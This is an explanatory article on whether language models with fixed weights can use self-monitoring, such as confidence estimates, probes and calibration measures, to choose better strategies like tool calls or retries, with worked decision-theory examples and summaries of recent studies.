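# Can a language model with fixed weights choose better strategies by monitoring its own thinking?

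## What metacognition means for a model with fixed weights

Metacognition is the monitoring and regulation of one's own thinking. Psychologists developed the idea to describe people, such as students deciding which chapter to study longer. Since about 2023, AI researchers have applied it to large language models, the programs behind chat assistants. Developers usually finish training a model before they release it, so a model in use normally cannot learn a new skill through practice. It can still approach a problem in more than one way, and information about its own performance might help it choose a better approach.

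Suppose a user asks such a model for 48,317 × 92,068, and the model has access to a Python interpreter. It starts to multiply digit by digit, writes that it may have dropped a carry, then switches to one line of code. A program around the model runs the code and adds the result, 4,448,449,556, to the text the model is working from. The model gives the user that number. Its learned parameters have not changed, so nothing from this exchange carries over when another user asks for a product.

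Those parameters, the weights, are the numbers (often billions of them) that training produces. To generate text, a computer uses the weights to perform a long calculation on the text so far, called the context. The intermediate values of that calculation, called activations, differ from one context to another. The calculation produces a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A program then picks a token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling, adds it to the context and runs the calculation again. The same weights can therefore produce many behaviors, because sampling involves chance and because the context changes, partly through what the model itself has written. Once the context includes the remark about the carry, a line of code may be more likely to come next than another row of digits.

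A model can answer a question correctly by chance, so one right answer is poor evidence of an ability. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) asked four small open models each question ten times without tools, and counted a model as able to answer it only if all ten answers were right. By that rule, Qwen3-8B failed 578 of 4,000 arithmetic problems, and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct failed 2,085.

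Context can matter even more. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of tasks ranging from calculations a model can do directly, such as 235 × 48, to trillion-scale arithmetic that it almost certainly cannot. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to first assess whether it needed a tool lowered its accuracy from 83.1% to 47.9%, with no change to its weights. The model wrote that it would call a tool but then never produced a valid call.

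### An object level and a meta level

The developmental psychologist John Flavell gave the classic description of metacognition in 1979. It has four interacting parts: goals, strategies, metacognitive knowledge and metacognitive experiences. Metacognitive knowledge is about oneself, kinds of task, and which strategies suit them. In the multiplication example, it would include "I drop carries" and "code does not". Metacognitive experiences are impressions of difficulty or progress that arise during the work. They bring up relevant knowledge, which then suggests a strategy. In *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, Oh and Gobet (2025) rewrote Flavell's account as an algorithm for language models, but they have not tested it on any.

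For Flavell, experience also revises what a person knows about their own thinking. A model with fixed weights can make such revisions only in text. For example, a note that mental multiplication failed can affect the next problem only while the note stays in the context.

Much of the recent work on language models borrows from a later account of how people learn and recall, *Metamemory* by Nelson and Narens (1990). It divides thinking into an object level, which does the task, and a meta level, which holds a model of what the object level is doing. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta level about how the work is going. Control is the flow back down, through which the meta level starts, continues, stops or alters the work. Control gives the meta level no information about the object level, so it needs monitoring to guide it.

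Nelson and Narens treated people's reports about their own thinking as readings from an imperfect instrument, whose distortions deserve study as much as its successes. In an experiment Nelson had run with a colleague, students studied each item until they were sure they would recall it, but later recalled 49%. Their faulty judgments still determined how long they studied, which is why Nelson and Narens count even distorted monitoring as a working part of the system.

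In a language model, the two levels are different roles of the same weights, which produce both the digits and the remark about them. The remark can influence later tokens because it enters the context. Activations from earlier in the text can also influence those tokens without any remark.

Monitoring can also occur without control. Nelson and Narens illustrate this with a time traveller who can watch history but not affect it. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) applies this description to language models whose stated confidence correlates with correctness but does not guide their actions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also treats the evidence for monitoring as stronger than the evidence for control.

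Some of that evidence supports a narrower conclusion than people usually draw from it. Sun and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, to predict from the question alone whether the model would fail without a tool. The probe did well, and they conclude that models already know when they need a tool. But the result shows only that the activations contain this information. Monitoring, as Nelson and Narens define it, requires a meta level to receive the information, and the experiment showed only that the researchers' classifier received it.

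### Confidence, and how to grade it

The signals researchers elicit most directly are a model's numerical estimates of its own success. Pre-attempt confidence is the estimate a model gives before it does any work on the problem. Post-attempt confidence is its estimate that an answer it has produced is right. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (Cao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) collects both as numbers between 0 and 1, using a prompt for the pre-attempt estimate that forbids any calculation. The model in the multiplication example stopped halfway, so its remark falls between the two.

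Cao and colleagues label the two numbers "feeling of knowing" and "judgment of learning", but their use of these terms differs slightly from that in psychology. For Nelson and Narens, a judgment of learning is a student's prediction of whether she will still recall an item on a later test, made when she can recall it now. They treat confidence in an answer just given as a separate, backward-looking judgment. Their feeling of knowing mostly concerns items a person cannot currently recall. The labels matter because Nelson and Narens report that people's various forward-looking judgments do not correlate highly with one another. We may therefore learn little about a model's confidence in its last answer from a finding about human judgments of learning.

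Researchers grade a model's confidence on discrimination and calibration, and a model can have either without the other. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy, so a well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence.

Suppose two models each answer ten questions and get six right. Model A gives every answer 60% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, because 60% of its answers are right, but it has no discrimination, because its confidence ratings don't help anyone find the four mistakes. Model B gives 95% confidence to each of its six right answers and 85% to each of its four wrong ones. Its discrimination is perfect, but its calibration is terrible, because none of the answers it rated at 85% are correct.

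The two models differ on both standard measures. AUROC is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. Over the 24 pairs here, model A scores 0.5, the level of chance, and model B scores 1. To compute expected calibration error (ECE), we group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Model A's ECE is 0, and model B's is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37.

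Model B is more useful for deciding when to try something else, provided someone has learned which confidence levels go with its mistakes. Retrying every answer below 90% catches all four mistakes, while retrying only those below 50% catches none. No threshold makes model A useful for this decision. Calibration matters more when the size of the risk affects the decision, for instance whether a given risk of error justifies running a search. Before relying on a model's reports, Cao and colleagues check both properties on 100 separate problems and require an AUROC of at least 0.60 and an ECE of at most 0.15.

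### The dispute over the word

Researchers disagree about what metacognition in language models is. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) surveyed the literature in *Metacognition in LLMs* and found that the word often describes plain reflection and revision, in which a model rereads its answer, criticises it and writes another. They accept this usage along with narrower ones. One group of researchers they cite uses the term only for a model's ability to evaluate its competence from its internal representations. Under another definition, for the related term "meta-reflection", a model must maintain its performance by changing strategy when a task's constraints change, in cases where keeping the old strategy would have lowered its performance.

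The objection to the broad usage is that a model can revise its work without using any information about itself. It can find the faulty step in a stranger's proof, and finding one in its own earlier text may take the same skill. Similarly, a model might send long multiplications to a calculator because it has learned a general rule about multiplication, rather than because it has assessed its own ability. But the ten-run test by Cheng and colleagues shows that some questions are within one model's reach and beyond another's, so a rule based only on the question cannot suit both models.

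To get stronger evidence, researchers intervene on the model's internal state. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which models learn from labelled examples to report which of their internal states is active. The experimenters then insert activations that encode a contrary belief, without changing the input text. A model that classifies by the wording alone should give the same report as before, but the reports changed with the inserted state. The paper presents this as preliminary evidence of monitoring.

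*Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) looks in a model's activations for a decision to call a tool before the visible reasoning begins, then suppresses or injects that signal and observes how the written reasoning changes. If a decision can come before the written reasoning, the model's remark about a dropped carry may explain a switch that was already settled. A written expression of doubt alone is therefore weak evidence that doubt caused a switch.

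A functional definition of metacognition is enough for asking whether a model chooses well. A system is metacognitive to the extent that it estimates how its own work is going or will go, and that estimate changes what it does next. Revision that a model applies to every answer, regardless of its assessment, does not count. The model does not need privileged access to its activations, since it may also form a useful estimate by reading its own unfinished work. The definition also implies nothing about consciousness, because an estimate can change a choice with or without any experience. *Agentic Large Language Models* suggests asking of each published finding what exactly the model monitors, how anyone knows this, and whether the result controls later steps.

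### Who does the choosing

In the multiplication example, the model made the choice within its own output, and a program ran the code only because the model had written it. Models often make such choices badly, some by overusing tools and others by underusing them. When Cheng and colleagues gave their models a calculator, Qwen3-8B used it unnecessarily on 1,526 of the 4,000 problems and neglected it on 140 where it was needed. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct neglected it on 1,559 problems that it could not reliably solve alone. These are small models, and the strongest current ones may have different rates. Neglecting the calculator is not confined to small models, though. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) warns that a model with a calculator available may still do a small multiplication itself and get it wrong.

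A harness, which is a program that prompts the model, reads its outputs and decides what runs next, can also make the choice. It might ask the model how confident it is after each attempt and have it try again whenever its confidence is low. The metacognitive harness of Cao and colleagues does this with a rule fitted to each model. The model then does only the monitoring, while the harness handles control.

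A separately trained controller can do more of the choosing. Sun and colleagues first had each model answer 900 training tasks without tools and recorded where it failed. They then trained a probe, a classifier that reads the model's activations at the end of the question, to predict those failures. On new tasks, it reached an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.96 across six models. The probe's prediction determines whether the reply opens with a sentence saying that the model can solve the problem directly or one saying that it needs a tool, and the model continues from there. Tool calls fell by 38% on average, and accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points. The model's own weights stayed fixed, unlike in self-training, where a model is updated on its own outputs, but the ability to choose still improved through training, because the probe was trained.

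Even then, the model may influence the decision. The inserted sentence only partly controlled what the Llama models did. The probe fully determined the choice between a direct answer and a tool call only when the researchers forced the reply to begin as one or the other.

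## When a self-assessment can improve the choice of strategy

A self-assessment helps with choosing a strategy only if it sometimes changes the choice. A model's confidence rating can't help if the harness sends every problem to Python whatever the rating is.

Decision theory gives the size of the possible benefit. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, trace the idea to Howard's 1966 work on the value of information, which Matheson applied to the choice of computations two years later. Let s stand for a strategy and z for a signal that is available before the choice, such as a stated confidence. If solving problems is all that counts, then:

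value of monitoring = E[max over s of P(success | s, z)] − max over s of P(success | s)

The second half is the best result possible without the signal. P(success | s) is the share of all problems that strategy s solves, and the maximum over s is the share that the best single strategy solves. In the first half, P(success | s, z) is the share that s solves among problems with a particular signal z, such as those where the model reports 60% confidence. The chooser picks the best strategy for each value of z, and E averages the results, weighting each value of z by how often it occurs. The difference between the halves is the extra share of problems solved by using the signal.

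### Two strategies and an imperfect signal

Suppose a model is given 60 logic puzzles and 40 long calculations. It can reason in words (strategy A) or write code (strategy B). Strategy A solves 90% of the puzzles but only 20% of the calculations, while strategy B solves 60% of the puzzles and 70% of the calculations.

| Choice | Puzzles solved (of 60) | Calculations solved (of 40) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
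| Always A (words) | 54 | 8 | 62 |
| Always B (code) | 36 | 28 | 64 |
| Better strategy for each kind | 54 | 28 | 82 |

Without a signal, the model does best by writing code every time, which solves 64 problems. A signal that always identified the kind of problem correctly would raise this to 82, so any signal about the kind of problem can add at most 18.

A real signal makes mistakes. Suppose it identifies each kind of problem correctly with probability q, and the model reasons in words when the signal indicates a puzzle and writes code when it indicates a calculation. On average, the model then solves 60 × [0.9q + 0.6(1 − q)] = 36 + 18q puzzles and 40 × [0.7q + 0.2(1 − q)] = 8 + 20q calculations, for a total of 44 + 38q.

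With q = 0.75, the model solves 72.5 problems, 8.5 more than if it always wrote code. With q = 0.5, the signal is no better than a coin flip, and the model solves 63, one fewer than if it always wrote code. The break-even point is q = 20/38, or about 0.53. The formula never gives a negative value because it assumes that the chooser knows how reliable the signal is and ignores it when it is too weak. A model that trusts a poor self-assessment violates this assumption and can do worse than it would with no self-assessment.

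A signal that is right more than 53% of the time overall may still not help. One that always indicates a puzzle is right 60% of the time, but it makes the model reason in words on every problem and solve only 62 of them. The calculation above assumes that the signal is equally reliable on both kinds of problem.

### Why low confidence is not enough

The signal helps in this example only because the two strategies fail on different problems. Suppose a better coding prompt raises strategy B's success on puzzles from 60% to 95%. Writing code every time now solves 57 puzzles and 28 calculations, 85 in total. A perfect signal also gives 85, because code is now the better choice for both kinds of problem. More generally, no signal can improve on always using B if B is at least as good as A for every value of z. The maximum inside the brackets is then always B's success rate, which averages to B's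 overall rate, so the formula gives a gain of zero.

A program can use the same principle to avoid useless work. *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013) describes a program for the board game Othello that skips any position whose evaluation could not change which move currently looks best.

A model's confidence in strategy A can therefore be excellent by the standard measures and still not help it choose a strategy. With the better coding prompt, low confidence in A correctly identifies the calculations, but the model should have been writing code on the puzzles too. Low confidence can also mislead. If a few problems are so hard that reasoning in words solves 10% of them and code solves 5%, the model's confidence in A should be lowest on those problems, but switching to code would halve its chance of solving them.

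The best choice depends on the difference between the strategies' chances of success on the problem at hand. Confidence in strategy A is a good enough guide to this difference when strategy B's success rate hardly varies. If code solved 64% of problems of every kind, the model could switch to code whenever its chance of success in words fell below 64%. The probe that Sun and colleagues trained predicts only whether a model will fail without a tool, so its usefulness depends on whether the tool works on the problems the model can't solve alone.

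### What thinking costs

Strategies and self-assessment both take time and money. *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2017) summarizes John Anderson's 1990 theory of human problem solving, in which people favor strategies with a high value of P × G − C, where P is the chance of success, G is what success is worth and C is the cost. To get the net value of monitoring, we can replace P(success) in the formula with P × G − C, then subtract the cost of producing the signal.

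Suppose writing code takes more resources than reasoning in words, and we subtract a fifth of a right answer each time the model writes code. In the original example, always writing code is now worth 64 − 20 = 44 right answers, and always reasoning in words is better, at 62. Following the signal is worth 32 + 42q, so the signal must now be right more than 71% of the time to beat always reasoning in words.

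The cost of code also changes when a model should switch to it. If code costs nothing extra, a model that is unsure which kind of problem it faces should write code when its chance of solving the problem in words is below about 64%. At the higher cost, that threshold falls to about 46%, so a harness that kept the 64% threshold would use code too often.

A signal that would otherwise be useless can also become useful when one strategy uses more resources than another. With the better coding prompt, code was more accurate than reasoning in words on both kinds of problem, but with this penalty for using code, reasoning in words scores higher on puzzles. Always writing code scores the equivalent of 65 right answers, while choosing the better strategy each time scores 74. Sun and colleagues' probe was useful in a similar way, since it saved many tool calls with only a small loss of accuracy.

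Producing the signal also takes time and compute. When the strategies use equal amounts of both, a signal with q = 0.75 adds 8.5 right answers per 100 problems, so it is worth using only if the resources spent on each assessment are worth less than 8.5% of the value of a right answer. In *Before you ‹think›, monitor* (Oh, 2025), a small model that rated each problem's difficulty, picked a strategy and checked its answer took 28% to 38% longer per problem than it did with two simpler methods.

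### Deciding whether to think more

A model could also assess a problem several times before choosing. AI researchers decide whether another assessment is worthwhile by estimating the value of computation, which is the expected improvement in the decision minus a penalty for the computation used. Russell and Eric Wefald developed a procedure that repeatedly runs the computation with the highest value and stops when none has a positive value. Russell's Othello program, which uses this procedure, won six of eight games against a standard search method that looked six moves ahead, and examined about 76,000 positions compared with its opponent's 4.6 million.

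To keep the estimates manageable, such programs often value each computation as if it were the last one before the decision. *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) showed that this assumption does not hold in general, although the paper's own program played well with it. Hay and colleagues explain that the assumption makes a program stop computing too early, because changing a decision often takes more than one computation.

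In the puzzle example, when using code takes no extra resources, a single assessment with q = 0.52 is worthless because it is below the break-even point. But if two independent assessments of that quality both indicate a puzzle, the chance of a puzzle rises from 60% to 63.8%. Reasoning in words is the better choice above 62.5%, so the second assessment changes the decision. A model that plans only one assessment ahead would not run even the first one.

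Assessment is also worthwhile only up to a point. Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy runs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the penalty for each computation. In the example, knowing the kind of problem for certain is worth 0.18 right answers per problem. If each assessment carries a penalty of 0.01 right answers, the model should therefore average at most 18 assessments per problem.

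### When the alternative is another try

A model can also assess an answer after producing it and try again with the same method if the answer looks wrong. Suppose its first attempts succeed half the time, and a monitor accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 100 problems, the monitor accepts 40 right answers and 15 wrong ones. It rejects the other 45, of which 10 are right and 35 wrong. If each retry has a 50% chance of success, the retries produce 22.5 right answers on average, which raises the final accuracy to 62.5%.

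A second attempt by the same model may well repeat the first mistake, since neither the weights nor the question has changed. Suppose instead that a retry succeeds on 80% of the problems the model solved the first time and on 20% of those it failed. If the model retried every problem, it would still get half of them right. But retrying only the 45 problems that the monitor sends back produces 15 right answers, 8 on problems the model had already solved and 7 on problems it had failed. The final accuracy is 55%, and the gain falls from 12.5 points to 5 even though the monitor is as accurate as before.

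Even a perfect monitor, which sent back all 50 wrong answers and no right ones, would raise accuracy only to 60% when mistakes repeat in this way, compared with 75% when retries are independent. Each figure is the oracle accuracy, the share of problems that at least one of the two attempts solves. Switching to a different method can therefore be better than retrying, even if the new method is no more accurate overall. With the imperfect monitor, a second method that also solves half of all problems, but whose failures are independent of the first method's, would bring accuracy back up to 62.5%.

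Whether to retry also depends on how much compute an attempt takes relative to the value of a right answer. If a right answer is worth the compute of five attempts, the 45 retries are worthwhile only when they add more than 9 right answers. Adding 12.5 would therefore justify them, but adding 5 would not.

A stricter monitor isn't necessarily better, even if the extra computation for retries doesn't matter. Suppose it accepts only 10% of wrong answers but, as a result, only 50% of right ones. Out of 100 answers, half of them right, it sends back 70, including 25 that were right. With independent retries, the final accuracy is 60%, compared with 62.5% for the less strict monitor.

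### Learning which strategy to use

To use the formula, someone has to find each strategy's chance of success given the signal. Computer scientists have long faced the same difficulty with ordinary programs. In *The Algorithm Selection Problem*, Rice (1975) asked how to choose among several algorithms for a task. COSEAL, a network of researchers in the field, defines the aim on its *Algorithm Selection* page as a mapping from problems to algorithms that gives the best expected performance over the problems likely to come up.

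Lieder and Griffiths point out that working out the best strategy from scratch, by fully analyzing the advantages and disadvantages of each, would usually take a person longer than carrying out the most accurate one. It could also lead to an infinite regress, in which one must first reason about how long to reason about reasoning. Conitzer and Sandholm (2003), in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, proved that choosing the best way to deliberate is itself computationally hard in three settings that most practical systems would have to deal with.

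The problem is easier when the choice is among a few complete strategies, because there is no long sequence of computations to plan. Lieder, Plunkett and colleagues, in *Algorithm selection by rational metareasoning as a model of human strategy selection*, used this simplification to choose among seven ways of sorting a list of numbers. Their program learned from 1,000 lists how a list's length and existing order affected each algorithm's running time and success. For a new list, it predicted both, subtracted a penalty for running time from the predicted success, and picked the algorithm with the highest result. Including the time spent choosing, it reached 88% of the highest possible sorting speed, while none of nine models based on earlier psychological theories exceeded 30%.

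People seem able to learn such choices too. Lieder and Griffiths describe an experiment in which 100 people practiced two sorting methods and then chose between them for new lists. They chose merge sort 82% of the time for long lists in nearly reverse order, which it sorted faster than the other method. The earlier theories, most of which assumed that people learn how well each strategy works on average, predicted that participants would fail to match the method to the list.

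Training can teach a language model a similar trade-off. Oh and Gobet describe a method by De Sabbata and colleagues that rewards a chain of reasoning according to how much it raises the log-probability of the correct answer, minus a penalty for each token. Models trained this way reasoned more briefly on easier problems. Computing the reward requires the correct answer, so a model in use has to rely on what it learned in training.

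The sorting program chose well using only properties of the list, without any self-assessment. A language model's self-assessment is worth obtaining only if it adds information that can't easily be read from the problem itself. In the puzzle example, a harness might tell calculations from puzzles just by counting digits, so the model's opinion would add little. Self-assessment can add more when success depends on which model is answering, as it did in the ten-run test by Cheng and colleagues. A digit limit that suited one of their models would send another to the calculator too often or too rarely.

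## How well models estimate their own confidence

A harness that chooses strategies by confidence needs a number to compare with a threshold. Researchers mainly get this number by reading the probabilities of the tokens in an answer, asking the model for a percentage, checking how often repeated answers agree, or training a predictor on the model's past successes and failures.

Estimating confidence from token probabilities takes almost no extra computation, because the model calculates them anyway. If a model answers a multiple-choice question by giving the token "B" a probability of 0.8, the harness can treat 0.8 as its confidence. For longer answers, a common method is to average the logarithms of the token probabilities, so that an answer doesn't score lower just for being long. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 give an average of −0.40, which is equivalent to 0.67 per token.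 But this average also reflects uncertainty about wording. When asked to name the first US president, for example, a model may split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington", even though they are the same answer.

Asking a model for its confidence as a percentage works even when the company doesn't reveal token probabilities, but models tend to reply with a few round numbers. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, cites a study by Dai in which more than 78% of ratings on a scale of 0 to 100 fell on three values. When two answers have the same rating, the ratings don't show which is more likely to be correct, so using so few values limits discrimination.

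A harness can measure agreement by sending a model the same question ten times and setting the confidence at 80% if eight of the replies match. This takes ten times the computation of a single answer and shows only that the answer is stable.

To train a predictor, researchers record how often a model succeeds on questions with known answers. They then fit a classifier, such as the probe that Sun and colleagues used, to those results, or retrain a copy of the model to predict them.

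### Two early measures: P(True) and P(IK)

Much of this research goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, that tested models with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the token probabilities of the largest models were well calibrated, and calibration generally improved with size. But changing the format by replacing the last option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration.

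Their first measure of self-assessment, P(True), is a form of post-attempt confidence. The model answers a question, then receives the question and its answer and must say whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability it gives to "(A)". Without examples in the prompt, most values were close to 50% and calibration was poor. Adding twenty examples made P(True) reasonably well calibrated. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped, although less for long answers such as computer programs. With these aids, the answers that the largest model rated above 50% were much more likely to be right than its answers overall.

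Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model may have more trouble judging its own answers because it is overconfident about them or because they tend to be borderline cases for it.

P(IK), the probability that "I know", is a form of pre-attempt confidence. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each question and recorded how many were right. They then added an output to the model and trained the whole network to predict its success rate from the question alone. The table gives the AUROC of the largest model's predictions, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

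| Test task | After training on trivia only | After training on trivia, arithmetic, story endings and Python |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Last word of a story passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School math word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training on trivia carried over very well to arithmetic but only weakly to the other tasks. Calibration carried over less well than discrimination. On most new tasks, the model underestimated its chances of answering correctly, so a harness with a threshold fitted to trivia would switch strategies too often. P(IK) did rise, as it should, when the prompt included a document relevant to the question or a correct hint for a math problem.

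### What a model learns from its own record

Four years later, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, investigated what this kind of training teaches. They took ten fairly small open models and five sets of multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic, which the models had to answer without written reasoning. For each set, they gave each model an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights, and a probe to read out a confidence value. They trained both to predict the probability that the original model gives to the correct option. They held back whole categories for testing, so a model trained on questions about surgery and pharmacology, for instance, was tested on ophthalmology.

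Before training, the models' stated confidence percentages had a correlation of only 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the correlation between the probe's output and accuracy was 0.73. Some of this difference may come from comparing written percentages with a probe. All the models also received plain text instead of the chat format that assistants normally receive, so the 0.04 may understate what such models can report in ordinary use. The adapted copies could no longer answer questions, so a harness would need the original model for the answer and the adapted copy for the confidence.

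Yax and colleagues then asked whether the trained confidence was following accuracy or something that usually goes along with it. They calculated how concentrated each model's answer probabilities were:

concentration = 1 − H / log M

Here M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. Concentration is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if a single option has all the probability. Suppose a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its concentration is 0.88 whether or not the favored option is right, but the model's accuracy on that question is 0.97 if the favored option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

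On medical topics outside the training data, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated at 0.94 with concentration and 0.81 with accuracy. Its confidence was high on many questions that it almost always got wrong. Its confidence also never fell below 25%, the level of random guessing, even though its accuracy on many questions did.

The result for arithmetic was different. The held-back category, multiplication by a single digit, closely resembled the addition, subtraction and harder multiplication in the training data. The same model's confidence on these questions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with concentration. But when the researchers tested arithmetic-trained models on science or medicine, confidence followed concentration again. Across all the test questions, confidence followed accuracy less closely and concentration more closely as the questions became less similar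 to the training data.

Yax and colleagues conclude that the models learned to estimate their confidence from two signals. On questions close to the training data, a model uses its own record on that type of question, which an outside observer could also learn. On other questions, it uses how settled its answer is, a signal that is available for any question. Models learned the second signal earlier in training. When the researchers moved the probe from the end of the network to the middle, the second signal remained, but most of the ability to track accuracy disappeared.

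Measuring how concentrated a model's probability is on one answer misses consistent errors, because the model can give a false answer as much probability as a true one. Its training text contains mistakes, and nothing in the model marks them as mistakes. Checking whether repeated samples agree misses these errors too, since a model that gives the wrong option 97% probability will choose it almost every time.

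If a model makes the same error every time, failing to detect it makes little difference when the model can only try again in the same way. If the model could instead search the web or run code, switching would help most on problems such as these, but its confidence would not prompt it to switch. The experiments covered only small, compressed models recalling facts or doing quick sums, so errors in long chains of reasoning may be easier or harder to detect.

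### Separating self-assessment from skill

Comparing two models by AUROC, which measures how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, can also mislead. A model that is bad at a task bases both its right and its wrong answers on weak evidence, so they are hard to tell apart even if it uses that evidence perfectly. Its AUROC might be low because it lacks skill at the task rather than because it assesses itself badly.

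Psychologists try to correct for this with a measure called meta-d′. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) argues that AI researchers should use it whenever they can. It comes from signal detection theory, which treats a choice between two options as based on noisy internal evidence. In one of the paper's tasks, a model must decide whether someone has removed a "the" from a sentence. The measure of skill, d′, is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average evidence for altered sentences and for intact ones. If a model reports a missing word in 84% of the altered sentences and 16% of the intact ones, its d′ is about 2.

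Meta-d′ applies the same scale to confidence. It is the d′ that an ideal observer, who used all the evidence, would need in order to produce the model's confidence ratings. Dividing it by the actual d′ gives the M-ratio:

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

If the model in this example has a meta-d′ of 1.5, its M-ratio is 0.75. An M-ratio of 1 would mean that its confidence ratings reflect all the evidence behind its answers.

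Servajean and Servajean tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three tasks: finding missing words, judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, and telling spoken sentences from written ones. Every M-ratio was above 0.5 but reliably below 1, so the confidence ratings were informative but did not reflect all the available evidence. On the missing-word task, GPT-5's d′ was more than twice that of either other model. Its M-ratio was also higher, but the gap was too small to establish a meaningful difference. Servajean and Servajean acknowledge that recent work has questioned whether the M-ratio is fully independent of skill.

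An earlier version of Cacioli's paper used the M-ratio for open-ended factual questions, but the revised version withdraws those results. A question such as "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" doesn't involve a choice between two options, so d′ can't be calculated for it. The earlier analysis instead treated the correctness of each answer as the signal to detect and the level of confidence as the response. It then calculated both d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of correctness against confidence, which forced their ratio close to 1 for any model. The small differences that remained mostly reflected whether confidence varied more among right answers or wrong ones. Servajean and Servajean recommend the measure for two-choice tasks, so their recommendation is compatible with Cacioli's position on open-ended questions.

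Cacioli replaced the M-ratio with a measure of how much knowing a model's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether its answer is right. On a set of trivia questions, the reduction ranged from 15% to 30% across four small open models. The July 2026 version also corrects the scoring program, which had rejected right answers when they appeared inside longer sentences, missing 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. After the correction, an earlier finding that less accurate models have more informative confidence no longer held. A human check found that about 18% of the answers the program still rejects are right.

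AUROC, the simpler measure, may be good enough for choosing a strategy. Cacioli's new measure ranks the four models in the same order. So does the improvement in accuracy when each model answers only the half of the questions on which it is most confident. Accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.0% for the model with the most informative confidence and from 62.7% to 80.1% for the one with the least. Four models are too few to establish a general rule. Still, a harness benefits from confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of why it does. The M-ratio is more useful to developers because it indicates whether a model could assess itself better without becoming better at the task.

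Confidence can also be less informative on some subjects than on others. All four models did worst on science and technology, so a harness designed around results from a general trivia test could rely too heavily on a model's confidence about physics.

### Self-knowledge or a guess from the question?

A model could do well on any of these measures just by recognizing questions that most people would find hard, such as one about an obscure football transfer. Kadavath and colleagues recognized this problem with P(IK), so they compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each model predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's, which suggests that the predictions were partly specific to the model.

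Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, studied the question without relying on what models say about their confidence. Ackerman designed two games for language models, drawing on experiments in which animals can skip trials they are uncertain about.

In the Delegate Game, a model can answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate, and its goal is to maximize the team's score. Ackerman first tested each model alone to find out which questions it could answer. The game prompt then showed the model 50 other questions and whether the teammate had answered each one correctly, so the model could estimate the teammate's ability. The questions came from GPQA, which contains difficult science questions, and SimpleQA, which contains factual questions. Ackerman used a multiple-choice and a short-answer version of each set.

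A model that can sense its own confidence should tend to keep the questions it had answered correctly on its own and delegate the others. A model that only recognizes hard questions would do much the same, so Ackerman controlled for surface cues. The controls for every question included its length and share of non-alphabetic characters. For GPQA they also included the field and human ratings of difficulty, and for SimpleQA the topic and the type of answer required. For models with available token probabilities, Ackerman added the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would answer correctly.

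The main result is a partial correlation between getting a question right alone and choosing to answer it in the game, after accounting for surface cues. Many models had a reliably positive value, but the highest across 17 models and all four question sets was about 0.3. Even in that best case, the model's earlier success explains only about 9% (0.3 squared) of the variation in decisions that the cues leave unexplained. Few models showed the effect on all four sets. Newer models tended to do better, and the newest one tested came out in August 2025, so current models may have improved further.

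The weakness comes partly from the models' token probabilities. When the models took the test alone, these probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.5 and 0.75, so a model that followed them would still keep many questions it couldn't answer. Ackerman therefore also measured how closely a model's decisions followed the entropy of its answer probabilities, whether or not its answers were right. These partial correlations reached nearly 0.5, which suggests that some models do use their uncertainty when deciding.

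Factors other than confidence also affected whether models answered or delegated. Some models rarely delegated even when the prompt showed a teammate who was always right, and OpenAI's models were almost always biased toward answering. Surface cues often affected decisions at least as much as the model's own uncertainty did, sometimes in the wrong direction. Nearly 30% of the cues that predicted delegation also predicted higher accuracy. For example, several models delegated more when a question asked for a number, although they had done better than average on such questions.

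Under the previous section's formula, monitoring has value only if it beats the best fixed strategy, which in this game is either answering everything or delegating everything. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat both, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. In most cases the team scored well below the better fixed strategy, so these models would have scored higher by ignoring their self-assessments and following that strategy.

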